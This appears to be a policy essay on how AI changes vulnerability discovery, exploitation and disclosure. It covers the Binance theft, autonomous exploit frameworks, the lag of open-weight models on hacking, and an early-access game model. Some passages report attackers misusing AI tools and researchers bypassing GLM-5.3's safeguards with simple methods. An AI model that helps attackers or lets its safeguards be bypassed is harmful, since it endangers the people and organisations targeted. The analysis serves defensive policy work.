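Some people were quick to blame AI. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted the commentator Eric Schiffer the next day, before Binance had published any findings. On 3 November, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was "just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026).

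Binance's incident report, which came out the same day, mostly describes old-fashioned deception. According to the summary in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that they had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the attackers had learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they approached a second engineer about a fake job at a fake company and held several rounds of interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive.

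In Binance's account, the attackers first used AI on 20 October, when they took control of two more developers' systems using the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the exchange's wallets. By 3 November, companies and authorities had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the money.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new part of the attack. Segal said of the other steps that "none of it required a model." Hackers had been using fake recruiters, malicious files and stolen passwords for years.

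Segal is persuasive about what the attackers needed, but it is harder to know what they used, because Binance could examine its own computers but not theirs. The attackers could have used AI to write the malware or to help run the fake company, and Binance might have found no trace of it. Segal and Zhao also each have an interest in their version of events. Segal's company makes a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, and Zhao's explanation makes the theft look less like a failure by the exchange he founded.

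The evidence so far favours Segal. The theft was about three times what US intelligence thinks North Korea stole in all of 2025, and none of the reported steps clearly required the attackers to have a zero-day or an AI system of their own. That makes it more doubtful that North Korea would gain much from a better supply of vulnerabilities. The theft also gives companies a reason to consider which systems their own AI tools can reach.

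### From patch to exploit

In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. By November it had, and that month's edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had automated the step from patch to exploit.

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that Google found on a server its operator had left exposed. The system used several AI models, some hosted locally, to identify the flaws fixed by new patches for popular web applications. It then wrote exploits for those flaws and ran them without human involvement, although someone still had to build the system and set it up.

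The same server held data from victims, which appear to be mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education. This is good evidence that the operator broke into real organisations, but weaker evidence that the AI-written exploits were responsible, because the server also held more conventional hacking tools. One comment in the system's settings was in Russian, but this is weak evidence of who ran it.

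The system targeted n-days, so a website that had installed the patch was safe from it. Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on n-days than to search for zero-days, since a patch gives them a limited amount of code to study. If that is right, AI may at first affect attacks more by helping attackers exploit organisations that are slow to update than by finding new flaws. Google also noted that such systems leave obvious traces when they run without restrictions, so for now they are easier to detect.

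The report also describes two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. Attackers exploited them as zero-days in late August. Once the flaws were public, researchers, including some at the security company Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, believes those attackers also used language models to build their exploits.

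The researchers' result shows what AI makes possible, but the campaign's timing of four days is within the usual interval that *SoK* found. That interval was just as short in 2022.

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) looked at totals rather than individual cases and concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. This does not necessarily conflict with *SoK*, because attackers could exploit more vulnerabilities without exploiting each one sooner. But a rise in the total does not show which attackers used AI.

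### States and criminals

State hackers and criminals both now use AI in real operations, for many of the same purposes. According to Google, both are using it more (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Google's September findings emphasised how far AI extends the reach of smaller groups (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*).

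In the published cases, states have mainly used AI to do more of what they already did. The Chinese campaign of 2025 and the Russian one of 2026 were ordinary espionage with fewer people doing the routine work. None of the state cases involved sabotage, and none showed a state attacking anyone with a zero-day that AI had found. The students' group in China came closest, but its link to the state is uncertain. US officials suspect that Chinese hackers used AI to breach the CIA and the FBI. That case could turn out to be more serious, but little about it is public.

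The change looks larger for criminals and individuals than for the strongest states. A single activist developed an exploit for an unknown flaw and used it on several organisations, which once took rare skill. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of a "Goldilocks zone". But the comparison is rough, because outsiders know little about how those states use AI.

The overlap also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was involved. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". If so, some attacks that look like a state's work will come from criminals, and states will find it easier to pass as criminals.

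### How company reports may skew the record

An AI company can see only the people who use its own models. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that what it saw on Claude was probably true of other leading models, but it had no way to check. No AI company can see hackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers unless they make a mistake, as the operator of the exposed server did. Saade said that a Chinese state hacker would do better to build something in-house. If the best-resourced states have done so, the public record overrepresents careless attackers and those who could not run a good model themselves.

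Google's method in May had a similar bias. Google could recognise an AI-written exploit because the criminals had left the model's comments and invented score in the code. More careful attackers would remove such signs, and investigators might then credit the work to a skilled person.

The companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. On the day it released its November findings, Google published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its own AI product as a defence. Anthropic argued in its 2025 report that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defenders. But companies also have a reason not to exaggerate, because a company that describes how hackers used its model also admits that its safeguards failed. Commercial interests probably affect which cases a company publishes and how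 it describes them more than whether the cases are real.

Press coverage can add to the distortion. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, whereas Anthropic had reported roughly 30 targets and a handful of break-ins.

Western governments are almost entirely missing from this record, as they are from the older record of state operations. The United States and its allies have strong hacking agencies and close ties to the companies that build the best models, so they are probably using AI too. An American company that noticed such an operation would have little reason to disclose it.

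## Why hurry to find and disclose vulnerabilities first?

Most of the attackers in the published cases used commercial models, whose makers could watch them and close their accounts. Nobody can do that to an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, and those models keep improving. Several AI developers and government bodies therefore want defenders to hurry. Their argument has three premises:

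1. Attackers will soon have the AI capability that the best-equipped defenders have now.
2. Defenders can find and fix many of the vulnerabilities that those attackers would find.
3. The fixes will reach users in time.

If all three are true, defenders should make the most of their head start, the period when they have an AI capability that attackers do not yet have.

Anthropic acted on this argument by giving trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview first, because it expected the model's hacking ability to spread to other models, as *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight ones as time for defenders to prepare. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber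 Landscape*, the think tank IAPS asks the US government to pay for vulnerability searches in open-source software and to set up a version of Project Glasswing for industrial equipment. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the case for early access mathematically. AISI's agreement is somewhat stronger evidence than Anthropic's because AISI does not sell the kind of model that Anthropic wants defenders to use.

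The argument for hurrying is mainly about fixing vulnerabilities, so it supports disclosure only as far as fixing requires it. That usually means a patch and a short notice, but not a full technical account. The argument also assumes that fixes will arrive in time, which is open to doubt. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) got an open-weight model to exploit Firefox flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

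### How soon will attackers catch up?

The best open-weight model in October 2026 was about as good at hacking as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai abroad), scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's capability index. Among closed models, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports scores of 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 and 165 for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

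The estimate counts back from October. AISI instead counts from one model's release to the other's, which tends to give smaller numbers. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, so by AISI's method it was about five months behind GPT-5.4.

In July, AISI's own estimate of the lag for open-weight models was four to seven months. On 70 short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it has few such networks to test on. The lag had shortened from the six to ten months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

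The gap has since stayed about the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new and better-protected networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, five months after Mythos 5.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average general lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These analyses use different tests, so the contrast with hacking may be smaller than it looks.

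A lag in months can also make two models sound closer than they are, because a model half a year behind is much worse when closed models are improving quickly. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). GLM-5.3 did better than any other openly available model that the security company Irregular had tested, but it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks even once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

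Even so, forecasts based on the lag have done fairly well. In the spring, IAPS used an estimated lag of seven months to forecast that adversaries could match Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and Mythos Preview by November, or sooner. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in June, at least on AISI's short exercises. In late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's index put GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, but AISI's result for Kimi K3.1 Pro leaves little doubt that open-weight models had caught up by November.

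The head start that began with Mythos Preview in April lasted about seven months at most, and a new one began with each stronger closed model. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, one as capable as GPT-6 Astra, whose results OpenAI published in September, would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat a jump as large as the one in April, but they did repeat that jump.

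### What could shorten or lengthen the lag

Some attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model. They can trick a closed model into helping, as hackers have done with Claude, or steal access to one, as the White House suspected had happened with Mythos. Defenders may have almost no head start over these attackers. The lag between closed and open-weight models is a better guide to when everyone else will catch up.

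Open-weight models are also cheap, so an attacker can partly make up for their weaker ability with more attempts. At the developers' list prices, one long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI had earlier found that raising the budget for a run from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, but a hacking group with good engineers would. IAPS notes that smaller models have completed simulated attacks with better supporting software.

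Safeguards matter too. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple methods that failed against Claude models in the same tests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM, and many hackers have misused Claude. But AISI also met few refusals from open-weight models, and anyone who has a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse.

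Open-weight developers can lengthen the lag by waiting to release their weights. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. A shortage of computing power would also slow open-weight developers, which is why IAPS wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports. Leading companies can slow rivals by preventing them from distilling their best models. The leading companies may also have unreleased models that are better than any in these comparisons, but those models add to the defenders' head start only if some defenders can use them.

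The six-to-seven-month estimate comes from an Epoch AI index built mostly from tests of exploit-building, but the case for hurrying depends on how well models find flaws. Open-weight models may be less far behind in that skill. Zhipu says that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test based on real software flaws, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It did worse than Western models on other security tests. If Zhipu's claim is right, defenders' head start in finding flaws was shorter than the index suggests.

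The premise that attackers will soon have the same capability is well supported. The dispute is over whether "soon" means in six months or immediately, and the answer varies by attacker.

### Would defenders find the same flaws?

An attacker's secret vulnerability stops being useful when somebody else finds it and the vendor fixes it. Suppose attackers hold *A* secret vulnerabilities and defenders find each one with probability *p*. If the fixes reach users, the attackers lose *A* × *p* of them on average. When *A* is 100 and *p* is 0.2, they lose 20. If *p* rises to 0.6 because similar AI systems find similar flaws, they lose 60.

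The value of *p* depends partly on how many flaws there are. Suppose the software contains 10,000 flaws and defenders fix 500 of them at random. Each flaw the attackers hold has a 5% chance of being fixed, so they lose about 5 out of every 100. If the software had only 1,000 flaws, the same work would make them lose about 50 out of every 100. People who favour hurrying therefore care about depletion, which happens when people fix flaws faster than programmers add new ones. As the supply shrinks, the same amount of searching covers more of what is left.

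Some flaws are easier to notice than others, so two searchers will find more of the same ones than they would by searching at random, even when there are very many to find. Rediscovery can therefore be common in software that still has many undiscovered flaws.

Removing 60% of an attacker's vulnerabilities protects a company less if several of them would each open its network. If three would, defenders must find all three to shut the attacker out. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, if the finds are independent, so the attacker still gets in 78% of the time. If defenders find only 20% of the vulnerabilities, the attacker gets in 99% of the time. When only one vulnerability would open the network, those figures fall to 40% and 80%. Hurrying therefore helps most where attackers have few options, which usually means well-defended targets.

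### What studies of human finders measured

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned whether looking for vulnerabilities was worth the effort. He studied when people had reported vulnerabilities in several operating systems, since reports on a given version should become rarer as it ages if the supply of flaws is running out. According to Landolt and colleagues, he found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities makes software much better. Rescorla reasoned that if the supply is very large, an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw a defender has just found, so disclosure would mostly teach attackers about flaws they would never have discovered.

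A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine*. They followed the operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years and traced 140 vulnerabilities back to the versions that had introduced them. About 62% had been in the code since before the study began. People reported fewer of these old flaws over time, as they would if the supply were running out. But the decline was slow, and the median old flaw lasted at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers also care about security more than most, so the result may be a best case. Even there, human searchers missed a flaw that must have been in the code during the study, and Mythos Preview found it when it was 27 years old.

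Neither study observed what attackers held in secret. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation came closer in 2017 with *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 and checked which of the underlying vulnerabilities had become public. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. A vulnerability and its exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

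In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published *Taking Stock*, which found much more overlap. They searched developers' records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and other software for flaws that more than one person had reported. Between 15% and 20% of the vulnerabilities had at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, the rate reached 20% within 90 days.

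The two 2017 estimates differ mainly because they measure rediscovery among different groups. In *Taking Stock*, Herr and colleagues measured how often people who report flaws to vendors find the same ones, and many of these people examine the same products for the same bounties. In the RAND study, Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds flaws that a secretive group already holds. The RAND estimate is more relevant to the argument for hurrying, but it rests on one collection, whose owners had strong reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. Out of 100 secret vulnerabilities, others would find about 6 in a year at the RAND rate and 15 to 20 at the *Taking Stock* rate.

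With numbers like these, a rush to find vulnerabilities would do little to reduce attackers' stockpiles during a six-month head start, because most of the flaws repaired would be ones that no attacker had. The case for hurrying depends on AI having raised the rate substantially.

### Why AI might change the rate

AI has probably raised the rate at which different parties independently find the same vulnerability. Thousands of human vulnerability researchers have different habits and training, while the handful of leading models learned from much the same text and code. Searches are also now cheap enough to repeat many times, so a flaw that one search would miss half the time will turn up eventually. And when attackers and defenders use the same open-weight model, they run nearly the same search.

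Other considerations support the opposite view. A model's answers vary between runs, and its results also depend on the software around it and on what the user asks. For example, all six flaws that AISLE found in curl were ones Mythos Preview had missed. Better models can also find deeper flaws that earlier searchers could not have noticed, which in effect increases the supply of flaws to find.

Landolt and colleagues write that AI agents can discover the same vulnerability independently and cheaply, but they don't measure how often this happens. Project Zero and Anthropic both gave more frequent rediscovery as a reason for shortening their disclosure deadlines. Both see many vulnerabilities, so their judgement is some evidence that rediscovery has become more frequent, but it doesn't establish how often it happens.

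The rediscovery rate would be simple to measure in principle. If one AI system finds 50 flaws in a program, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists, the second system has rediscovered 20 of the first one's 50, or 40%. The same numbers give a rough estimate of the total number of flaws in the program, 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100, using a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if both systems favour the same easy flaws, as people suspect AI systems do. The companies with long lists of unpublished vulnerabilities could make this comparison, but they would have to show each other their lists.

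How much an attacker loses also depends on how it found its vulnerabilities. Human specialists found most of a leading state's existing stockpile, and AI searches may overlap less with their findings than with those of other AI searches. Suppose that people found 80 of an attacker's 100 vulnerabilities and AI found 20, and that defenders' AI finds the first kind with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The attacker would lose 16 + 12 = 28 vulnerabilities. If the proportions were reversed, it would lose 4 + 48 = 52. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Hurrying may therefore do less damage to the stockpiles that states have now than to those that AI-equipped attackers would otherwise build next year.

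If attackers' models will soon find most of the flaws that defenders' models have found, speed is more useful and delay is riskier. A defender who leaves a long list of flaws unfixed can then expect others to compile much the same list.

### Are the flaws running out?

There is little sign so far that easily found vulnerabilities are running out. In August, months after Project Glasswing began, Zhipu said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. The total included flaws in browsers and operating systems, some about 40 years old. The count is Zhipu's own and may include flaws that Glasswing's participants had already found but nobody had yet fixed. Still, an average of nine per project does not suggest that few easy ones are left.

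At the end of October, Lambert (2026) described the growth in disclosed vulnerabilities as exponential and expected that it "will take a long time to level off" (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). By mid-November, the year's CVE total was already twice that of 2025, which fits this view.

But the number of newly found vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how many are left, because more searching can turn up more flaws even as fewer remain. A better sign of depletion would be a fall in the number of serious flaws found per dollar of searching, using the same model on the same program. That figure would have to account for new code. IAPS points out that developers can have AI check software before they release it, which would slow the arrival of new flaws, and it considers this the most effective remedy in the long run.

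The supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities will probably shrink faster in some software than in others. A browser that several well-funded teams search every week could run low on flaws that current models can find, while a hospital's scheduling program that perhaps nobody has searched would still have the flaws it started with. Fixing well-known software may therefore push attackers towards obscure software that is easier to attack.

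States with a lot of computing power may also care less about losing the zero-days they hold. IAPS expects individual zero-days to lose value as more people find the same flaws. It also expects these states to train specialised systems that search a chosen target's software for new vulnerabilities when needed, rather than rely only on a stockpile. Against such a state, the number of flaws left to find matters more than how many defenders remove from its current stockpile.

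A different objection is that most attackers don't need secret vulnerabilities. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) argued in September that flaws several years old were keeping opportunistic criminals "well fed", and that no rise in the use of zero-days was visible yet. Salt Typhoon's success with old flaws supports this argument. For those attackers, *A* is close to zero, so a hurried search for new vulnerabilities does nothing to stop them, and installing existing patches would do more. However, Sanabria's point is about the present. He also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes good enough to do the whole job, and by November Google had found a system that automated a large part of it.

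The premise that defenders can find flaws before attackers do is therefore plausible but poorly measured. Defenders can certainly find many flaws, but the number that attackers would also have found is a guess. The best estimates come from a time when people, rather than AI, did the searching.

### A model of the head start

Landolt and colleagues ask what an AI laboratory should do with a new model that helps both attackers and defenders. Earlier economists treated disclosure as a question of timing. In a 2008 paper by Ashish Arora and colleagues, the best deadline was long enough for the vendor to write a patch and short enough to pressure it to do so. That works if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime. Landolt and colleagues argue that cheap AI searches make attackers more likely to find it, so the timing of disclosure protects people less and the timing of a model's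 release matters more.

The paper uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond. The laboratory moves first by choosing whether to release the new AI model to everyone at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both. The defender and the attacker then race over the same one to three vulnerabilities for 48 weekly rounds.

In Landolt and colleagues' model, each side attempts one step on one vulnerability each week. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker can find the flaw and build an exploit, or wait for the patch and build one from that. The exploit then does damage each week in proportion to the share of users who have not installed the patch. That share falls by 11 percentage points a week after the patch ships, so full protection takes about nine weeks. This rate is based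 on an industry figure of 63 days for the average repair.

A better model raises the chance that a step succeeds. If a step succeeds with probability *k* each week, it takes 1/*k* weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, the researchers use 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. A defender with the same model needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37, plus a week to ship, or about 10.2 weeks. The older Claude Opus 4.6 has lower rates for the same four steps, at 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.29.

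A rough calculation using these rates compares the policies for a single vulnerability. It uses averages and leaves out the possibility that the attacker works from the patch. The last column gives the total damage, where 1 equals one week with every user exposed.

| Who gets Mythos Preview | Patch ships | Exploit ready | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides at once | week 10.2 | week 7.1 | 7.6 |
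| Neither side | week 13.2 | week 11.7 | 6.0 |
| The defender only | week 10.2 | week 11.7 | 3.1 |

If both the attacker and the defender get the model, the attacker has an exploit three weeks before there is a patch. If neither gets it, the exploit and the patch both come later, but the exploit still comes first. The patch comes first only if the defender gets early access to the model. Even then, it comes only about a week and a half before the exploit, and about 17% of users have it by the time the exploit is ready, so early access reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

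The full model, which includes luck and the attacker's second route, leads to the same ranking. Landolt and colleagues first gave both sides the same AI model and moved up through five generations, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. The frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's overall result barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22 (closer to zero is better). They call this a Red Queen's race because both sides improve but neither gets ahead. When they instead kept the attacker at the level of Opus 4.6 and gave the defender Mythos Preview, the defender's result improved to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26. A lead over the attacker's model helped the defender far more than an equal improvement on both sides.

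The laboratory also loses by waiting, and the researchers set this loss at 0.05 for each week that the attacker goes without the model. That comes to 1.2 for a 24-week delay and 2.4 for withholding the model throughout. With two vulnerabilities and that loss, the best policy was to give the defender 24 weeks (168 days) of early access. To see how much this depended on uncertain inputs, they redrew the success rates 150 times for each step from one model generation to the next. Early access was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest share for Mythos Preview. The best length of early access varied much more. For a single vulnerability, the median best length for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks.

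### What the model takes for granted

In the model, the attacker stays exactly one generation behind until the laboratory decides otherwise. No rival company releases a similar AI model, nobody publishes one with open weights, and nobody steals access. The result depends heavily on this assumption, since the benefit of early access comes entirely from the gap. A window of 168 days, or about five and a half months, is within the longer estimates of the open-weight lag but exceeds the shorter ones. In practice, a laboratory can choose when to release its own AI model, but the length of its head start depends on its competitors.

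The result also depends on both sides racing to find the same one to three flaws. The attacker has nowhere else to look, so every flaw the defender fixes is one the attacker was after, and *p* from the earlier example is 1. The model assumes this value, which the rediscovery studies were meant to estimate. If the real figure is nearer 0.2, most early patches would close flaws that no attacker was about to find, and the benefit of early access would be correspondingly smaller.

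The success rates are less certain than their decimals suggest because they are estimates. The researchers gave test results and other evidence to GPT-5.1, had it play five kinds of security expert, and averaged the answers. By these estimates, every model succeeds at writing patches at least as often as at building exploits, whereas Heldt and colleagues found that AI systems scored worse at repair than at attack in three of five environments. This difference could matter a good deal, because the researchers found in their own analysis that the rates for writing and testing patches affect the outcome most. If the patch-writing rate for Mythos Preview were half as high, the defender would need about 13.4 weeks and would finish after an attacker who had only Opus 4.6. Early access would still be better than a simultaneous release.

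Two of the model's simplifications are less worrying. Its defender can see how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can, and its attacker cares only about damage, not cost. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge both, and argue that the first doesn't affect the choice between policies and that the second makes the estimated harm an upper limit. They also caution against reading the 168 days as a precise recommendation, because they chose the penalty for delay themselves and have not checked the timescale against any real release.

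The model has a single defender, who gets the new system and uses it on everything that matters. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations. Neither the clinic nor the small company that made its document reader was among them. The clinic could have gained from the head start only if somebody with access had thought to search that program for vulnerabilities.

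## How could a rush to disclose do harm?

If somebody with access to Mythos Preview had searched the document reader, the company would have received a report and released its patch sooner. But the clinic would still have had to wait for the scanner's maker, and in the meantime anyone could have studied the patch. The early find might therefore have revealed the flaw to attackers when none of them knew about it.

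This is the oldest objection to rushing to disclose, and probably the best. Other objections concern the people who write the patches, and the possibility that a flood of disclosures leads to more attacks overall.

### Users who patch late

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) summarised their classic 2012 study of attacks between 2008 and 2011. They used download records from 11 million Windows computers to find when files that exploited a vulnerability had first appeared. They identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. These zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities, they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold.

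That figure is the extreme case, and growth from a handful of victims easily produces a huge multiple. The method also missed many known zero-days, including some that attackers had used through web pages or against carefully chosen targets. But the objection depends only on the general pattern that a flaw threatens a few people for a long time while it is secret, then everyone who hasn't updated once it is published.

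Bilge and Dumitras noted that vendors prioritize flaws about to become public, and that people still disagreed about whether faster patching was worth the extra attacks. They did not conclude that disclosure was a mistake.

Disclosing a flaw can help people who install the patch promptly and harm people who don't, as a rough calculation shows. An undisclosed flaw might stay secret for 6.9 years, the average lifetime in RAND's collection, or about 2,520 days. A user who installs the patch 30 days after its release faces 30 days of greater danger instead of 2,520 days of lesser danger. That user is better off if a day of the secret flaw is more than 1.2% (30 ÷ 2,520) as dangerous as a day of the published one. For the town hall's neglected computer, which gets the update after fourteen months, the threshold is about 17%.

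AI makes both published and secret flaws more dangerous. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues reported in June 2026, in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, that Mythos Preview could turn published patches into working exploits within hours. AI also makes searching for flaws cheaper, so attackers are more likely to find a secret one themselves. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, in which releasing an update discloses the flaw. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for zero-days cheaply. AI makes that condition easier to meet, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that disclosure is best.

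Even well-run organisations struggle to close the patch gap. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues think this is relatively fast. Firefox updates itself, but its fixes had been public in the source code for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Many organisations take much longer because they have to test each patch in case it crashes their systems, and because many patches require downtime, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* explains. Mozilla has since moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which helps its users, but hospitals can't restart their equipment whenever a vendor releases a patch.

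### How quickly do attackers follow?

Published figures for the time from disclosure to exploitation differ by months. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, tracks the mean time to the first exploitation it observes. ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve* gives that mean as 63 days for 2018–19, five days for 2023 and about minus seven days for 2025. The mean can be negative because attackers exploit some vulnerabilities before they are disclosed.

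VulnCheck, which keeps a larger list of exploited vulnerabilities than CISA does, reports a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). It also counts how many vulnerabilities attackers had exploited by the day the CVE record came out. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives the shares for earlier periods.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
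| Mean time to exploitation (Mandiant) | 63 days (2018–19) | about −7 days (2025) |
| Median time, all newly exploited vulnerabilities (VulnCheck) | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Median time, only those confirmed within 90 days (*SoK*) | 2–5 days (2022) | 2–5 days (to mid-2026) |
| Share exploited by the day of publication (VulnCheck) | 24% (2024), 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) |

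The sources differ mainly in which vulnerabilities they include. VulnCheck's median covers flaws that attackers began exploiting years after publication, and *SoK* leaves those out. Mandiant's mean depends heavily on the proportion of zero-days, so it can drop even if attackers exploit published flaws no sooner.

Only VulnCheck's median clearly fell in 2026, and not because attackers exploited more vulnerabilities in the first weeks after publication. They exploited roughly 200 within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). The speed Mythos Preview showed in tests has therefore not yet appeared clearly in the totals, but this is only partly reassuring because attackers were already fast.

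Attackers ignore most disclosures. VulnCheck confirmed exploitation of 422 vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers, about 1% of the year's total, according to BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* (2026). The 1.4% mentioned earlier instead compares newly exploited vulnerabilities of any age with all newly published ones. That ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. VulnCheck (2026) also found that more than half of the 884 vulnerabilities first seen under attack in 2025 dated from earlier years. An organisation that patches late is therefore in danger from a small number of flaws, many of them old, and its main difficulty is knowing which ones.

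### What maintainers can absorb

A maintainer who receives a report has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it matters, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything and prepare a release. In many open-source projects, the maintainer is a volunteer.

At first, most of the AI-written reports these volunteers received were junk. Curl's maintainers ended their bug bounty in January 2026, after spending much of their time on AI reports of flaws that did not exist. Newer reports are often right, as rclone's maintainer found, so maintainers cannot simply delete them.

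WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes a talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University, who searched for vulnerabilities with undergraduates and AI models, using the Linux kernel as a test case. They found about 1,000 vulnerabilities, faster than they could report them, because they considered a report complete only if it included detailed research and a proposed fix. The team thought responsible disclosure was already broken because disclosure often creates more risk.

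A fixed deadline makes such a backlog more dangerous. Suppose a project receives 25 valid reports a week and can fix ten, so its backlog grows by 15 a week. A report that arrives after nine weeks is behind 135 others and will wait more than 90 days, so a finder with a 90-day deadline will publish it before it is fixed. With a 30-day deadline, this starts to happen in the third week.

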